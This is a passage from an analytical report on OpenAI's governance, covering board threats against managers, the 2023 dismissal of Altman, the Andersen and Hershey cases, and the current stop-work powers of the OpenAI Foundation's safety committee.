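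The terms investors eventually accepted also suggest that they cared more about money than about removing the board. OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The SoftBank financing still went ahead. If the investors had mainly wanted to remove the board, they would have had good reason to walk away then. Instead, they took uncapped shares in a company still controlled by the nonprofit, which had certain powers to stop the company's work.

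### Microsoft's price for its consent

Wetter testified that Microsoft had no board seat and "zero voting rights", but its old veto over major decisions covered OpenAI's restructuring. Without the restructuring, OpenAI would not get SoftBank's money, so Microsoft could ask for a lot in return for its approval.

Much of the bargaining was over the size of Microsoft's share in OpenAI. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum in September 2025 that gave Microsoft 32.5%. New investment had reduced that to 27% by the time the deal closed on 28 October. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply new computing.

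Another term took away one of the board's powers. According to GeekWire, the earlier agreement let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo described the 2023 terms differently at the trial, saying that Microsoft's access already included AGI. If GeekWire is right, the board could have kept the most dangerous technology from its largest investor without closing the company. Since October 2025 an independent panel has had to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

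Here Microsoft was clearly bargaining over something the board could do, but its reasons still look commercial. OpenAI had brought it nearly $9.5 billion in revenue by March 2025, according to Wetter's testimony in Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, and no company would want a few directors at another organisation to be able to end its access to a product on that scale. After a further revision in 2026, Microsoft no longer had to pay for access to OpenAI's models. Nadella told an analyst that it had the rights "all the way to ’32 and we fully plan to exploit it", as quoted in *Satya Nadella says he’s ready to ‘exploit’ the new OpenAI deal*.

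Microsoft now has less control over OpenAI's supply of computing power. Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion computing contract with Amazon, and it now uses several suppliers. Microsoft could no longer shut OpenAI down by withholding its machines, as some investors had hoped it would in 2023. But if a future board let OpenAI fail before 2032, Microsoft would already have a licence to OpenAI's models and could again offer jobs to the people who built them.

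## Does the threat restrain managers or provoke them to disarm the board?

Microsoft, the investors and the staff moved against OpenAI's board mostly after it dismissed Altman. But managers who know that a board could end their company have reason to respond long before a crisis. They might become more careful, as supporters of such boards hope, or they might try to stop the board from ever using its power.

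### Comply, disarm or defy

Suppose a board wants managers to do something they would rather not do, such as delay a product. The managers and the investors who back them have three choices. They can comply, which costs them *G* in lost profit. They can remove the board's power, by replacing directors or rewriting the rules, which costs *C*. Or they can defy the board and hope it does nothing. Defiance costs them *p* × *L* on average, where *p* is the probability that the board responds by destroying the company and *L* is what they would lose if it did.

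They will choose whichever is cheapest, so the threat restrains them only if *G* is smaller than both *C* and *p* × *L*.

*L* is $86 billion, OpenAI's valuation in the planned share sale, as given in the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*. The other numbers here are invented, and all costs are in billions of dollars.

| Chance of destruction (*p*) | Comply (*G*) | Remove the board's power (*C*) | Defy (*p* × *L*) | Cheapest choice |
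|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 4.3 | Removal |
| 5% | 2 | 10 | 4.3 | Compliance |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 0.86 | Defiance |

Managers ignore the threat at 1%. At 5%, they take it seriously but obey only if the board is hard to remove.

If removing the board costs managers $1 billion and complying costs $2 billion, making the threat more believable never leads them to comply. It only moves them from ignoring the board to disarming it. It also raises the most they would spend on disarming it, from $860 million if they see a 1% chance that the board will carry out its threat to $1.72 billion at 2%. Above about 2.3%, defiance has a higher expected cost than compliance, so the maximum stays at $2 billion.

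A board that wants managers to obey therefore has to be hard to replace or ask for very little. Asking for little is less effective when a board makes many requests, as boards do, because managers only have to remove its power once. Suppose each request costs managers $500 million and replacing the board costs $1 billion. Managers would grant a single request, but if they expect ten, complying would cost $5 billion, and replacing the board at the start is much cheaper. Defying all ten, with a 5% risk each time that the board destroys the company, would mean a 40% chance of losing it.

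An attempt to disarm the board can also fail, and the directors might respond by destroying the company. In the table's 5% case with cheap removal, an added risk of just over 1% that they do so would make compliance the better choice for managers. A board could therefore protect itself by treating an attack on its membership as seriously as a dangerous product, provided it recognises the attack in time.

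Managers can also make defiance safer by hiding it. If the board discovers half of their defiant acts and would end the company over one discovery in ten, then *p*, the chance that a defiant act ends the company, is 5%. If they hide enough that the board discovers only a tenth, *p* falls to 1% and defiance becomes the option that loses them the least. Hiding may take almost no money or effort, and it leaves every director in place.

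The model treats managers and investors as one person, but nobody at OpenAI stood to lose the whole $86 billion. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, although he had an indirect interest through another firm, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the Musk trial. For him, *L* was probably mostly the loss of his position and of the company he had spent years building. Each investor would have preferred someone else to pay for removing the board, since all of them would benefit from its removal.

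### How managers treated the board before November 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board in advance. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). This was the first concern about Altman that Zilis raised inside the company. Toner was less surprised, because she was used to the board not hearing about things. She testified that it led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

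In the model, this looks most like defiance by managers who thought *p* was close to zero. The directors complained, but no account describes them imposing any penalty, so managers could reasonably have concluded that surprising the board would have few consequences.

But OpenAI's managers may not have been thinking about the board at all when they launched ChatGPT. By several accounts the company saw it as a low-key research preview, and developers already had access to the kind of model behind it. Toner herself said in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, that the launch showed how quickly these companies make decisions under competitive pressure. Managers under that pressure can neglect the board without planning to weaken it.

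Toner's broader charge is harder to attribute to haste. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by "withholding information", misrepresenting events and sometimes lying. Hetzner also quotes her as saying that the directors took so long to act because he always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation". She said on the same podcast that he hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

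Some of her examples concern the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the committee's approval, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it didn't need one. David Schizer, the nonprofit law expert who testified for Musk, said that a board couldn't accept an unreviewed release and a false assurance about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts they had put to him.

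If Toner is right, the board, as in the example about hiding, could not punish what it did not know about. Fear among the staff further limited what it learned. One person told Bloomberg News that employees approached directors warily because they worried about what would happen if Altman found out (*OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions*, 2023). Two executives eventually gave the board screenshots and other documents to support their complaints about him, but Toner said they had not felt comfortable doing so earlier. According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*, she also said both had since tried to play down what they had told the directors.

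### The fight over board seats

Altman's attempt to remove Toner in October 2023 is the closest match to disarming the board in the model. He told her that her paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's sources, he worried that criticism from a director would make regulators suspect deeper problems.

He then told some other directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." McCauley disputed this, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's memory. But people familiar with the later negotiations told Bloomberg that Altman had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for a director's removal. The board declined the offer because an apology might have made this incident look like the whole reason for his dismissal.

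The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted the day after Altman's return was agreed, thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. Gwern argued that without her, Altman would have had a temporary majority that could appoint a friendly replacement, then more friendly directors, until he controlled the board permanently.

Removing Toner would have given Altman a majority if Sutskever sided with him, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have outvoted D'Angelo and McCauley. If removing her took four of the six votes, as removing the chief executive did, Altman also needed D'Angelo or McCauley to agree, which would explain why McCauley's opinion mattered so much. But Sutskever was already building a case against Altman, so Altman might not have had that majority. Gwern allowed for this by referring to the votes that Altman "thought he" had.

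Gwern used the same reasoning to explain why the directors had not filled vacant seats. Each side knew that one appointment could decide who controlled the board. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) says the directors deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add, and that Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates, including one from Open Philanthropy. The digest misspells several names and gives only one side's complaint. Altman and Brockman may have thought the candidates were unsuitable, and the outside directors also had an interest in appointing people who agreed with them.

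The contest shows how low *C* could be at OpenAI. On a board of six that chose its own members, a few conversations might have been enough to change who controlled the company. Altman's attempt failed, and it did him much more harm than a low *C* would suggest. Toner said the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing him, and that what he told them about her further damaged their trust in him.

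Altman doesn't seem to have known about those discussions. He testified that his removal was an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise (Quartz, 2026). He had good reason to say so in court, but his account is consistent with his having expected to meet only Sutskever on the call where the board dismissed him. If he was surprised, he probably wasn't trying to remove Toner to save his job, let alone to stop the board from destroying OpenAI. He may simply have been angry about the paper and worried about the regulator.

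### OpenAI's reply and the outside review

At the trial, Altman disputed that the board had dismissed him for lying, saying there had been miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. OpenAI had answered Toner's podcast in 2024 with a statement from its board chair, Bret Taylor, who said the company was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and otherwise relied on the outside review.

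The special committee formed by the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected his dismissal to ease problems in management and "did not anticipate that [their] actions would destabilize the Company". Taylor added that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

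These findings answer Toner less fully than OpenAI suggested. Taylor stressed that worries about safety had not caused the dismissal, but Toner's complaint was that the directors couldn't believe what Altman told them, including about safety. The lawyers did find a loss of trust. They also concluded that the board's original statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, "accurately recounted" its reasons for dismissing him. This confirms that the directors believed the accusation, though not that it was true.

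All of this is hard to check because OpenAI never published the full findings. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that WilmerHale had reported orally and that only a press release of about 800 words was published. Directors who had dismissed Altman had made the review a condition of leaving, so they presumably expected more. In a joint statement carried by Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

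However, the most useful finding for the question of threats is that the directors did not foresee the instability. This finding also fits Sutskever's deposition and the accounts of Bloomberg's sources.

### Restraint, provocation or no threat at all

Supporters of a powerful board can argue that it restrains managers even if it never uses its most extreme power. McCauley came closest to this view when she testified that, on joining in 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about an organisation "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

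The best argument that the threat restrains managers is that outsiders would rarely see it happen. If OpenAI's managers dropped a reckless plan because they expected the board to object, the public would probably never have heard about it, whereas the quarrels reached the newspapers. Altman's conduct also offers some support. He kept telling the directors that safety approvals were in order or unnecessary, and he probably wouldn't have bothered if he had thought the board was powerless. Even if some of those assurances were false, he seems to have wanted to avoid the board's disapproval.

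But the board could dismiss Altman, and he could have feared dismissal without imagining that the board would let OpenAI collapse. McCauley's optimism also depended on managers keeping the board informed. By the end she had "real doubts" that the directors could trust what Altman told them, so her account is better evidence of the structure's purpose than of how it worked in practice.

Gwern comes closest to arguing, in an account of the fight over board seats, that strong boards provoke managers into disarming them. A former OpenAI researcher made a related criticism, telling The New Yorker that Altman built governance structures that constrained him "on paper" and later manoeuvred around them, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Toner and McCauley concluded more broadly in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance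 cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

The argument that the threat provokes managers is strong in theory, because the managers whom a board most needs to restrain have the most to gain from replacing it. The October attempt shows that a chief executive might try to replace the board well before any crisis. It doesn't show that he did so because the board could destroy the company. Gwern does not mention that possibility, and a chief executive whose board posed no such threat would also like to choose his own directors. Toner and McCauley blamed profit, which would give managers a reason to escape oversight whether or not the board could end the company.

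The remaining possibility is that nobody threatened to destroy OpenAI before the crisis, so the company's earlier history can't show whether such a threat restrains managers or provokes them. Taylor comes closest to stating this view, though he was describing the outside review, not arguing about threats. Directors who did not expect to endanger the company could hardly have used that danger as leverage. Toner had also avoided answering a journalist's question about halting OpenAI's work.

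A threat can be unspoken, and some investors may have worried about what a determined board could do. But there is very little evidence that this worry shaped how Altman treated the directors. The most convincing view is that there was no threat to test before 17 November 2023. There is evidence of provocation, but it concerns the board's everyday power to supervise and dismiss its chief executive.

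The model fits better after that date. Once people believed OpenAI might collapse, Microsoft was ready to spend about $25 billion on hiring its staff, and Altman agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by one that "would work with me". But both were reacting to a dismissal that had already happened, and they would probably have done much the same if Toner had never mentioned the mission.

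### What would settle the question

Private messages from before the dismissal would be the most direct evidence. If managers postponed a launch because they feared the board might shut the company down, the threat restrained them. If Altman or an investor wanted Toner gone because she seemed willing to let OpenAI fail, the threat provoked them. If they discussed the board at length and never considered that it might end the company, there was no threat for them to respond to. Musk's lawsuit made many private messages public, but the ones that reveal the most about people's fears of the board date from the crisis itself. WilmerHale's interview notes might help, if OpenAI released them.

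Following one company before and after its board blocked a release, or otherwise showed that it would accept a large loss, would be more informative than comparing companies. Founders who give their boards strong powers are probably more cautious to begin with, so their managers might behave well for reasons unrelated to any threat. If managers brought the directors fuller safety records and delayed doubtful products after the board acted, that would be evidence of restraint. If they started lobbying over board seats or asking investors to rewrite the rules, that would be evidence of provocation. The difficulty of replacing directors would have to stay the same throughout, because the model predicts that, at the same value of *p*, managers comply with a secure board but remove a weak one. OpenAI offers no such comparison for the years before 2023. Altman moved against Toner after a critical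 paper, and no account describes the board blocking a release before then.

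## What happened when other bodies could impose a sanction fatal to a company?

In 2002, two bodies outside AI tried to use powers drastic enough to end a company or sell it off. American prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with a crime, although its lawyers warned that the charge alone would destroy it. Within six months the firm had almost disappeared. That summer, the trustees of a charity that funds a school for poor children tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company, which the charity controlled, but gave up in less than eight weeks.

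Neither case is encouraging for a board that relies on one drastic power. Andersen plainly believed the threat but did not give in, partly because giving in looked almost as dangerous. Hershey's trustees had a good legal case and backed down anyway. According to a well-known theory of regulation, a threat of closure is more believable as the last of a series of penalties than as the only one, but the evidence for this is mixed.

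### Arthur Andersen

Andersen audited Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts that Andersen's staff began destroying Enron documents on a large scale on 23 October, days after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, opened an inquiry. They stopped on 9 November, once the SEC had served the firm with a demand for documents. The Justice Department charged Andersen with obstructing justice on 14 March 2002.

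Prosecutors and the SEC shared the power to end Arthur Andersen. Prosecutors could seek a conviction, which would be fatal because an SEC rule barred convicted felons from auditing public companies without a waiver. The SEC would not promise one. Andersen's 28,000 partners and employees in the United States had the most to lose, though few of them had done work for Enron.

Andersen's lawyers believed the threat, since they called an indictment a death sentence. They proposed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while a company carries out reforms. Andersen offered to restructure itself and accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors insisted that the firm itself also admit wrongdoing, but it refused. In late April it offered to admit only that some employees had done wrong, and prosecutors rejected the offer.

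Brickey blames Andersen for doing too little, too late. But the firm also had no safe way to comply, and Schelling's point is that a threat works only if complying makes the threatened party safe. A guilty plea would have brought the same SEC ban as a guilty verdict, and Andersen feared that state regulators would revoke its licences even if it settled. Its partners also struggled to decide anything by the prosecutors' deadline, and it wasn't clear who had the authority to negotiate for them.

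Andersen's staff campaigned against the prosecutors. Hundreds of them chanted outside the courthouse, many in Andersen T-shirts, and others held rallies in Houston, Washington and Philadelphia. The firm set up an internal web page to help employees write to Congress, appealed to the President and reportedly spent $1.5 million on publicity.

None of this persuaded the Justice Department. Unlike OpenAI's board, prosecutors did not need the staff to stay, so a walkout would only have made the firm collapse sooner.

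A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 after a six-week trial. The firm closed its public auditing practice at the end of August. By then it had fewer than 3,000 people left in the United States, most of them winding up its affairs.

It is hard to say how much of this the prosecution caused. Newspaper reports cited by Brickey show that two rivals had dropped merger talks because of Andersen's liabilities by the day the charge became public, and that clients were already leaving that week. Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors, has written that the firm faced "the prospect of crippling civil liability" over Enron anyway (quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*). Ainslie's *Indicting Corporations Revisited* accepts that many problems brought Andersen down but finds a "clear causal connection" between the conviction and Andersen's inability to audit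 public companies. The two views are compatible, since the conviction removed whatever chance of recovery Andersen still had, which may have been small.

Three years later, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The justices considered what prosecutors had to prove about the firm's instruction to employees to destroy documents, and SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* reported that they ruled for Andersen unanimously. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that it was "striking how little culpability" the trial judge's instructions to the jury required. Legal experts told the New York Times that the Court had not settled whether Andersen acted with criminal intent.

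The ruling did not clear Andersen, and it came too late to save the firm. The Cato Institute's *Has Pendulum Swung Too Far* describes the outcome as a corporate death sentence carried out before the appeals were over. Anyone with this power, including a board, has to accept that a later finding of error won't bring the company back.

### What prosecutors did next

After Andersen, prosecutors turned to the kind of settlement the firm had asked for. According to Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*, the company usually pays a fine and promises reforms, and the Justice Department drops any charges after two or three years if the company has kept its promises. Andersen itself had signed one of these settlements in 1996, but the department now began using them for many large companies that it might once have prosecuted. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death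 Penalty*, argues that in doing so the department implicitly accepted that a conviction could destroy these companies.

The threat therefore seems to have become less believable after prosecutors carried it out. Companies surely noticed what happened to Andersen, but officials also saw thousands of people lose their jobs over what a small part of the firm had done.

Coffee argues in *Crime and the Corporation* (2022) that the result is a poor deterrent. He calls it a system of "more carrots than sticks" and notes that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price. Managers have little reason to fear a penalty that shareholders barely notice.

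Alexander and Arlen (2018), in *Does Conviction Matter?*, see an advantage in the settlements. Government agencies can often exclude an offending company from their programmes, and a deferred prosecution lets many of them decide whether to do so. On this view, the problem in Andersen's case was that a severe penalty was tied to a conviction in advance. This made the threat more credible, but it also meant that prosecutors could not offer Andersen a plea it could survive unless the SEC agreed.

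### Does a conviction usually kill a company?

Lawyers and officials widely believed that a criminal conviction could destroy a company, and they had Arthur Andersen in mind. Markoff pointed out that nobody had checked what happens to companies after they are convicted. He used a public database of convicted organisations to trace what became of publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010.

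Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from the draft that Markoff sent to law reviews. Of the 51 convicted companies he found, 36 were still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name. Another 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff judged that none failed because of its conviction.

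Zero failures in 51 cases is good evidence that conviction is not usually fatal, but it does not rule out a risk large enough to matter for a large employer. If each conviction had a 5.7% chance of destroying the company, a sample of 51 would still contain no failures about one time in twenty.

Selection bias is a bigger problem, because prosecutors who feared destroying a company could offer it a settlement. The companies that were convicted were therefore probably those most likely to survive. The sample also leaves out firms without publicly traded shares, such as Andersen, which was a partnership.

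Markoff allowed for some of this by proposing that prosecutors ask whether a conviction threatens a company's "core business", and reserve deferred prosecutions for cases where it does. Andersen fits this exception well because auditing public companies was central to its work and required both legal permission and a reputation for honesty. By contrast, a manufacturer convicted of a pollution offence can usually go on selling its products.

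The common belief that a conviction destroys a company was therefore true of the company that inspired it but not of most others. The belief may also have reduced prosecutors' leverage. If they overestimated the damage a conviction would do, they held back a serious penalty that most companies would have survived.

The Andersen case has one large weakness as a comparison for a board, because the Justice Department did not own Andersen and lost no asset when it closed. Public companies still needed auditors, so the work had to move to other firms, which the SEC also supervised. In the terms used earlier, the transfer share was high but the new owners were acceptable. A nonprofit board would lose its main asset and might not trust the new owners. Prosecutors must also convince a jury before anyone is punished, whereas a board can act on its own judgement.

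### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey founded a chocolate company and a boarding school in Hershey, Pennsylvania, and he left a charitable trust to pay for the school. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, report that the trust held roughly 30% of the company's shares and more than 75% of the votes. The trustees therefore controlled a large business on behalf of a charity, much as OpenAI's directors did.

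The trustees wanted to sell because too much of the school's money depended on one company. Klick and Sitkoff report that Hershey shares made up more than half of the trust's assets, and that an adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's. The state attorney general's office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2002 that the Hershey Trust planned to sell the company. Investors were delighted, and the share price rose that day from $62.50 to $78.30. Almost everyone else with an interest in the company was appalled. Its chief executive told employees with tears in his eyes and said publicly that he disagreed with the trustees. Six former trustees opposed the sale. Residents started a "Derail the Sale" campaign and put up yard signs, one of which read "The Hershey Trust—An Oxymoron". They feared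 that a buyer would cut jobs and close plants.

The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor that autumn, and both he and his opponent opposed the sale. On 23 August Fisher asked a local court to block it until the judge could decide whether it was proper. On 3 September a former Hershey chief executive testified that a buyer would look for savings, probably starting with the main plant, which was nearly a hundred years old. The judge granted a temporary injunction the next day, citing the likely harm to employees and the community.

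Fisher's office argued that the public is the "ultimate beneficiary" of every charitable trust, so the trustees could not use theirs to harm the public. The trustees answered that the public benefits when a trust achieves its stated purpose, which in this case was to run a school. They added that the founding deed did not require them to protect jobs in the town.

Toner made the same argument as the Hershey trustees when she separated OpenAI's mission from the company's survival. In Hershey's case, it was the stronger legal argument. According to press reports at the time, most legal experts expected a higher court to overturn the injunction. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted either way on the sale, but says that the attorney general and the courts inverted basic trust law.

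The trustees met on 17 September without waiting for the appeal court to rule on the injunction. They had a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. After ten hours they voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The next day the appeal court upheld the injunction by four votes to one, on the narrow ground that the judge had some reasonable basis for it.

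Part of the explanation is personal. The chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. The trustees had nothing obvious to gain from the sale, so, like OpenAI's outside directors, they had little personal reason to put up with months of abuse and litigation.

The opponents then made it hard to try again. In November 2002 the state passed a law requiring trustees in this position to notify the attorney general and the company's employees in Pennsylvania before selling. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary, for instance to keep the company viable. Ten trustees stepped down, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale, and four people from central Pennsylvania joined the board. In 2016 Lincoln Daily News reported that Hershey still accounted for more than two-thirds of the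 trust's investments.

Klick and Sitkoff compared Hershey's share price with the price predicted from ordinary market movements. They found that news of the sale raised the company's value by more than 25% and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's.

The school almost certainly lost money, since its trustees gave up a sale at well above the market price. The claim that society as a whole lost $2.7 billion is weaker, because share prices reflect gains to shareholders, and some of those gains might have come at the expense of laid-off workers or a buyer who paid too much. The company announced layoffs in 2007 even though it had not been sold, so the trustees' retreat protected the town less than residents had hoped.

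The failure of Hershey's trustees to sell the company shows how people with no votes can stop a controlling charity when a public official takes their side. It can't show whether a destructive threat restrains anyone, because the trustees wanted to sell the company, not close it, and weren't using the sale to make its managers behave. A closure would presumably have met even stronger resistance, since it would have eliminated more jobs and earned the school less. But an auction takes weeks, which gives opponents time to organise, whereas a board can halt a product in a day. Hershey also had a whole town behind it in an election year, which few companies have.

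### A ladder of sanctions

Andersen's prosecutors and Hershey's trustees each faced an outcry because their proposals were so drastic. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite built a theory of regulation around this problem. They argued that a regulator whose only serious sanction is closing the company will find that sanction politically impossible to use except against the most outrageous offenders. Companies know this, so they ignore the threat in ordinary cases.

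Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was for the regulator to escalate one step at a time. It begins with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, and if the company still resists, it moves to civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally revocation. If the company cooperates, the regulator returns to milder measures. They drew this as a pyramid because they expected regulators to settle most cases at the bottom and very few at the top.

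They wanted to keep the most severe sanction. They thought a regulator that had it as a last resort could be gentle most of the time, because companies would know that resistance would lead to it.

An example with invented numbers shows how lesser sanctions can make the threat of closure more believable without reducing the harm closure does. Suppose closing a factory does the public 100 units of harm. One offender in five is determined to keep breaking the rules and will do 200 units of harm if it stays open. The other four are careless and will eventually fix the problem without doing lasting harm. The regulator can't tell the two kinds apart.

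If the regulator can only close a factory or do nothing, it does nothing, because leaving an offender open causes an average loss of 40 (a fifth of 200), while closing the factory causes a loss of 100. Determined offenders therefore face no penalty.

Suppose the regulator can also impose a fine, and that four in five of the careless firms respond to it at once but none of the determined ones do. Of every 100 offenders, 36 ignore the fine, of which 20 are determined and 16 are careless. Because more than half of these firms are determined, leaving one of them open costs about 111 on average. Closure is now the better choice, so a firm that has ignored a fine has reason to expect closure.

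A determined offender can exploit escalating sanctions by obeying just enough to look careless. It pays the fine, behaves for a while and then offends again. Brickey's account of Andersen's record shows that the firm had already faced several increasingly severe sanctions before Enron.

| Date | Client involved | What Andersen accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Colonial Realty | $3.5 million settlement with Connecticut and a one-year ban on state contracts |
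| 1996 | Colonial Realty | $10.3 million payment and a deferred prosecution, with no admission of wrongdoing |
| June 2001 | Waste Management | $7 million fine, a formal censure and a permanent court order not to break securities law again |

By the time the SEC announced the 2001 penalties, Andersen had promoted one of the partners the SEC suspended and put him in charge of managing risk worldwide. Four months later, its staff were shredding Enron's papers. As Ayres and Braithwaite would predict, the earlier sanctions gave prosecutors a much stronger case for charging Andersen as a repeat offender, but they did not make the firm more careful.

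Tests of the theory have produced mixed results. Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991). They found that executives' expectations of punishment explained little about which homes followed the rules. This supports starting with persuasion, but it gives little reason to think that fear of the harshest sanction was making the homes comply.

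Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the theory more directly in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using survey answers from Australian businesses about how the country's competition regulator had treated them. They found only limited support for the idea that companies behave better when a regulator is lenient with those that cooperate and tough with those that resist.

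A 2009 Dutch study of food and product safety inspectors by Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk suggests one reason is that escalating sanctions can't guide a company that misreads how far they have escalated. Inspectors differed over how to handle the same offence, and businesses often saw the inspectors' actions as harsher than intended.

None of the three studies compared regulators that had graduated penalties with regulators that could only close firms, so the central claim about closure rests mostly on argument. The claim is still persuasive because it explains why officials hesitate to use a penalty that harms so many bystanders.

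A board would find it harder than a regulator does to escalate from warnings to heavier sanctions. Inspectors can check conditions in a nursing home themselves, and the home can't replace them after the first warning letter. A board depends on the company's managers for information, and those managers may be able to replace its members before it goes beyond a warning.

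## Which powers to stop work do the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic hold now?

OpenAI's nonprofit can now stop the release of a model without ending the company. A committee of its board holds this power, even over models that have passed the company's own safety tests, and in October 2025 OpenAI promised two state attorneys general to keep it in place. At Anthropic, an independent trust elects most of the directors, but the founders have a say over who fills the seat that would decide a close vote.

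Neither company has given its overseers a clear right to shut it down. OpenAI's committee has formally asked for a delay twice. OpenAI took bigger steps in 2026, when it paused training and shelved a model it had planned to release, but management appears to have made those decisions.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and holds 26% of its equity, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI made commitments to each of them.

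The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares called Class N. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, only the Foundation's board may appoint the directors of the business, and it may also remove them. The Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds the shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. OpenAI agreed to a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the business does about safety and security. The committee can order precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release.

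Management applies those thresholds. A group of staff assesses each model under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, but Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can stop a release that he has approved. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thought the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

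On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In a dispute about safety, this duty would give them a better answer to a lawyer like the one Toner faced in 2023. The directors who fired Altman told staff that their decision had nothing to do with safety practices, so the new duty might not protect a board that acted for the same reasons.

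The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the California memorandum, and neither side can end that agreement alone.

The committee's power therefore has outside backing that the Charter never had. But the attorneys general can insist only that the committee keeps its authority to halt work, and OpenAI would be keeping that promise even if the committee never used the authority.

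### Two boards with nearly the same members

Until September 2026, every director of the Foundation except one also sat on the board of the business. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation could remove the directors of the business, but the people who held that power were mostly those same directors, including Altman.

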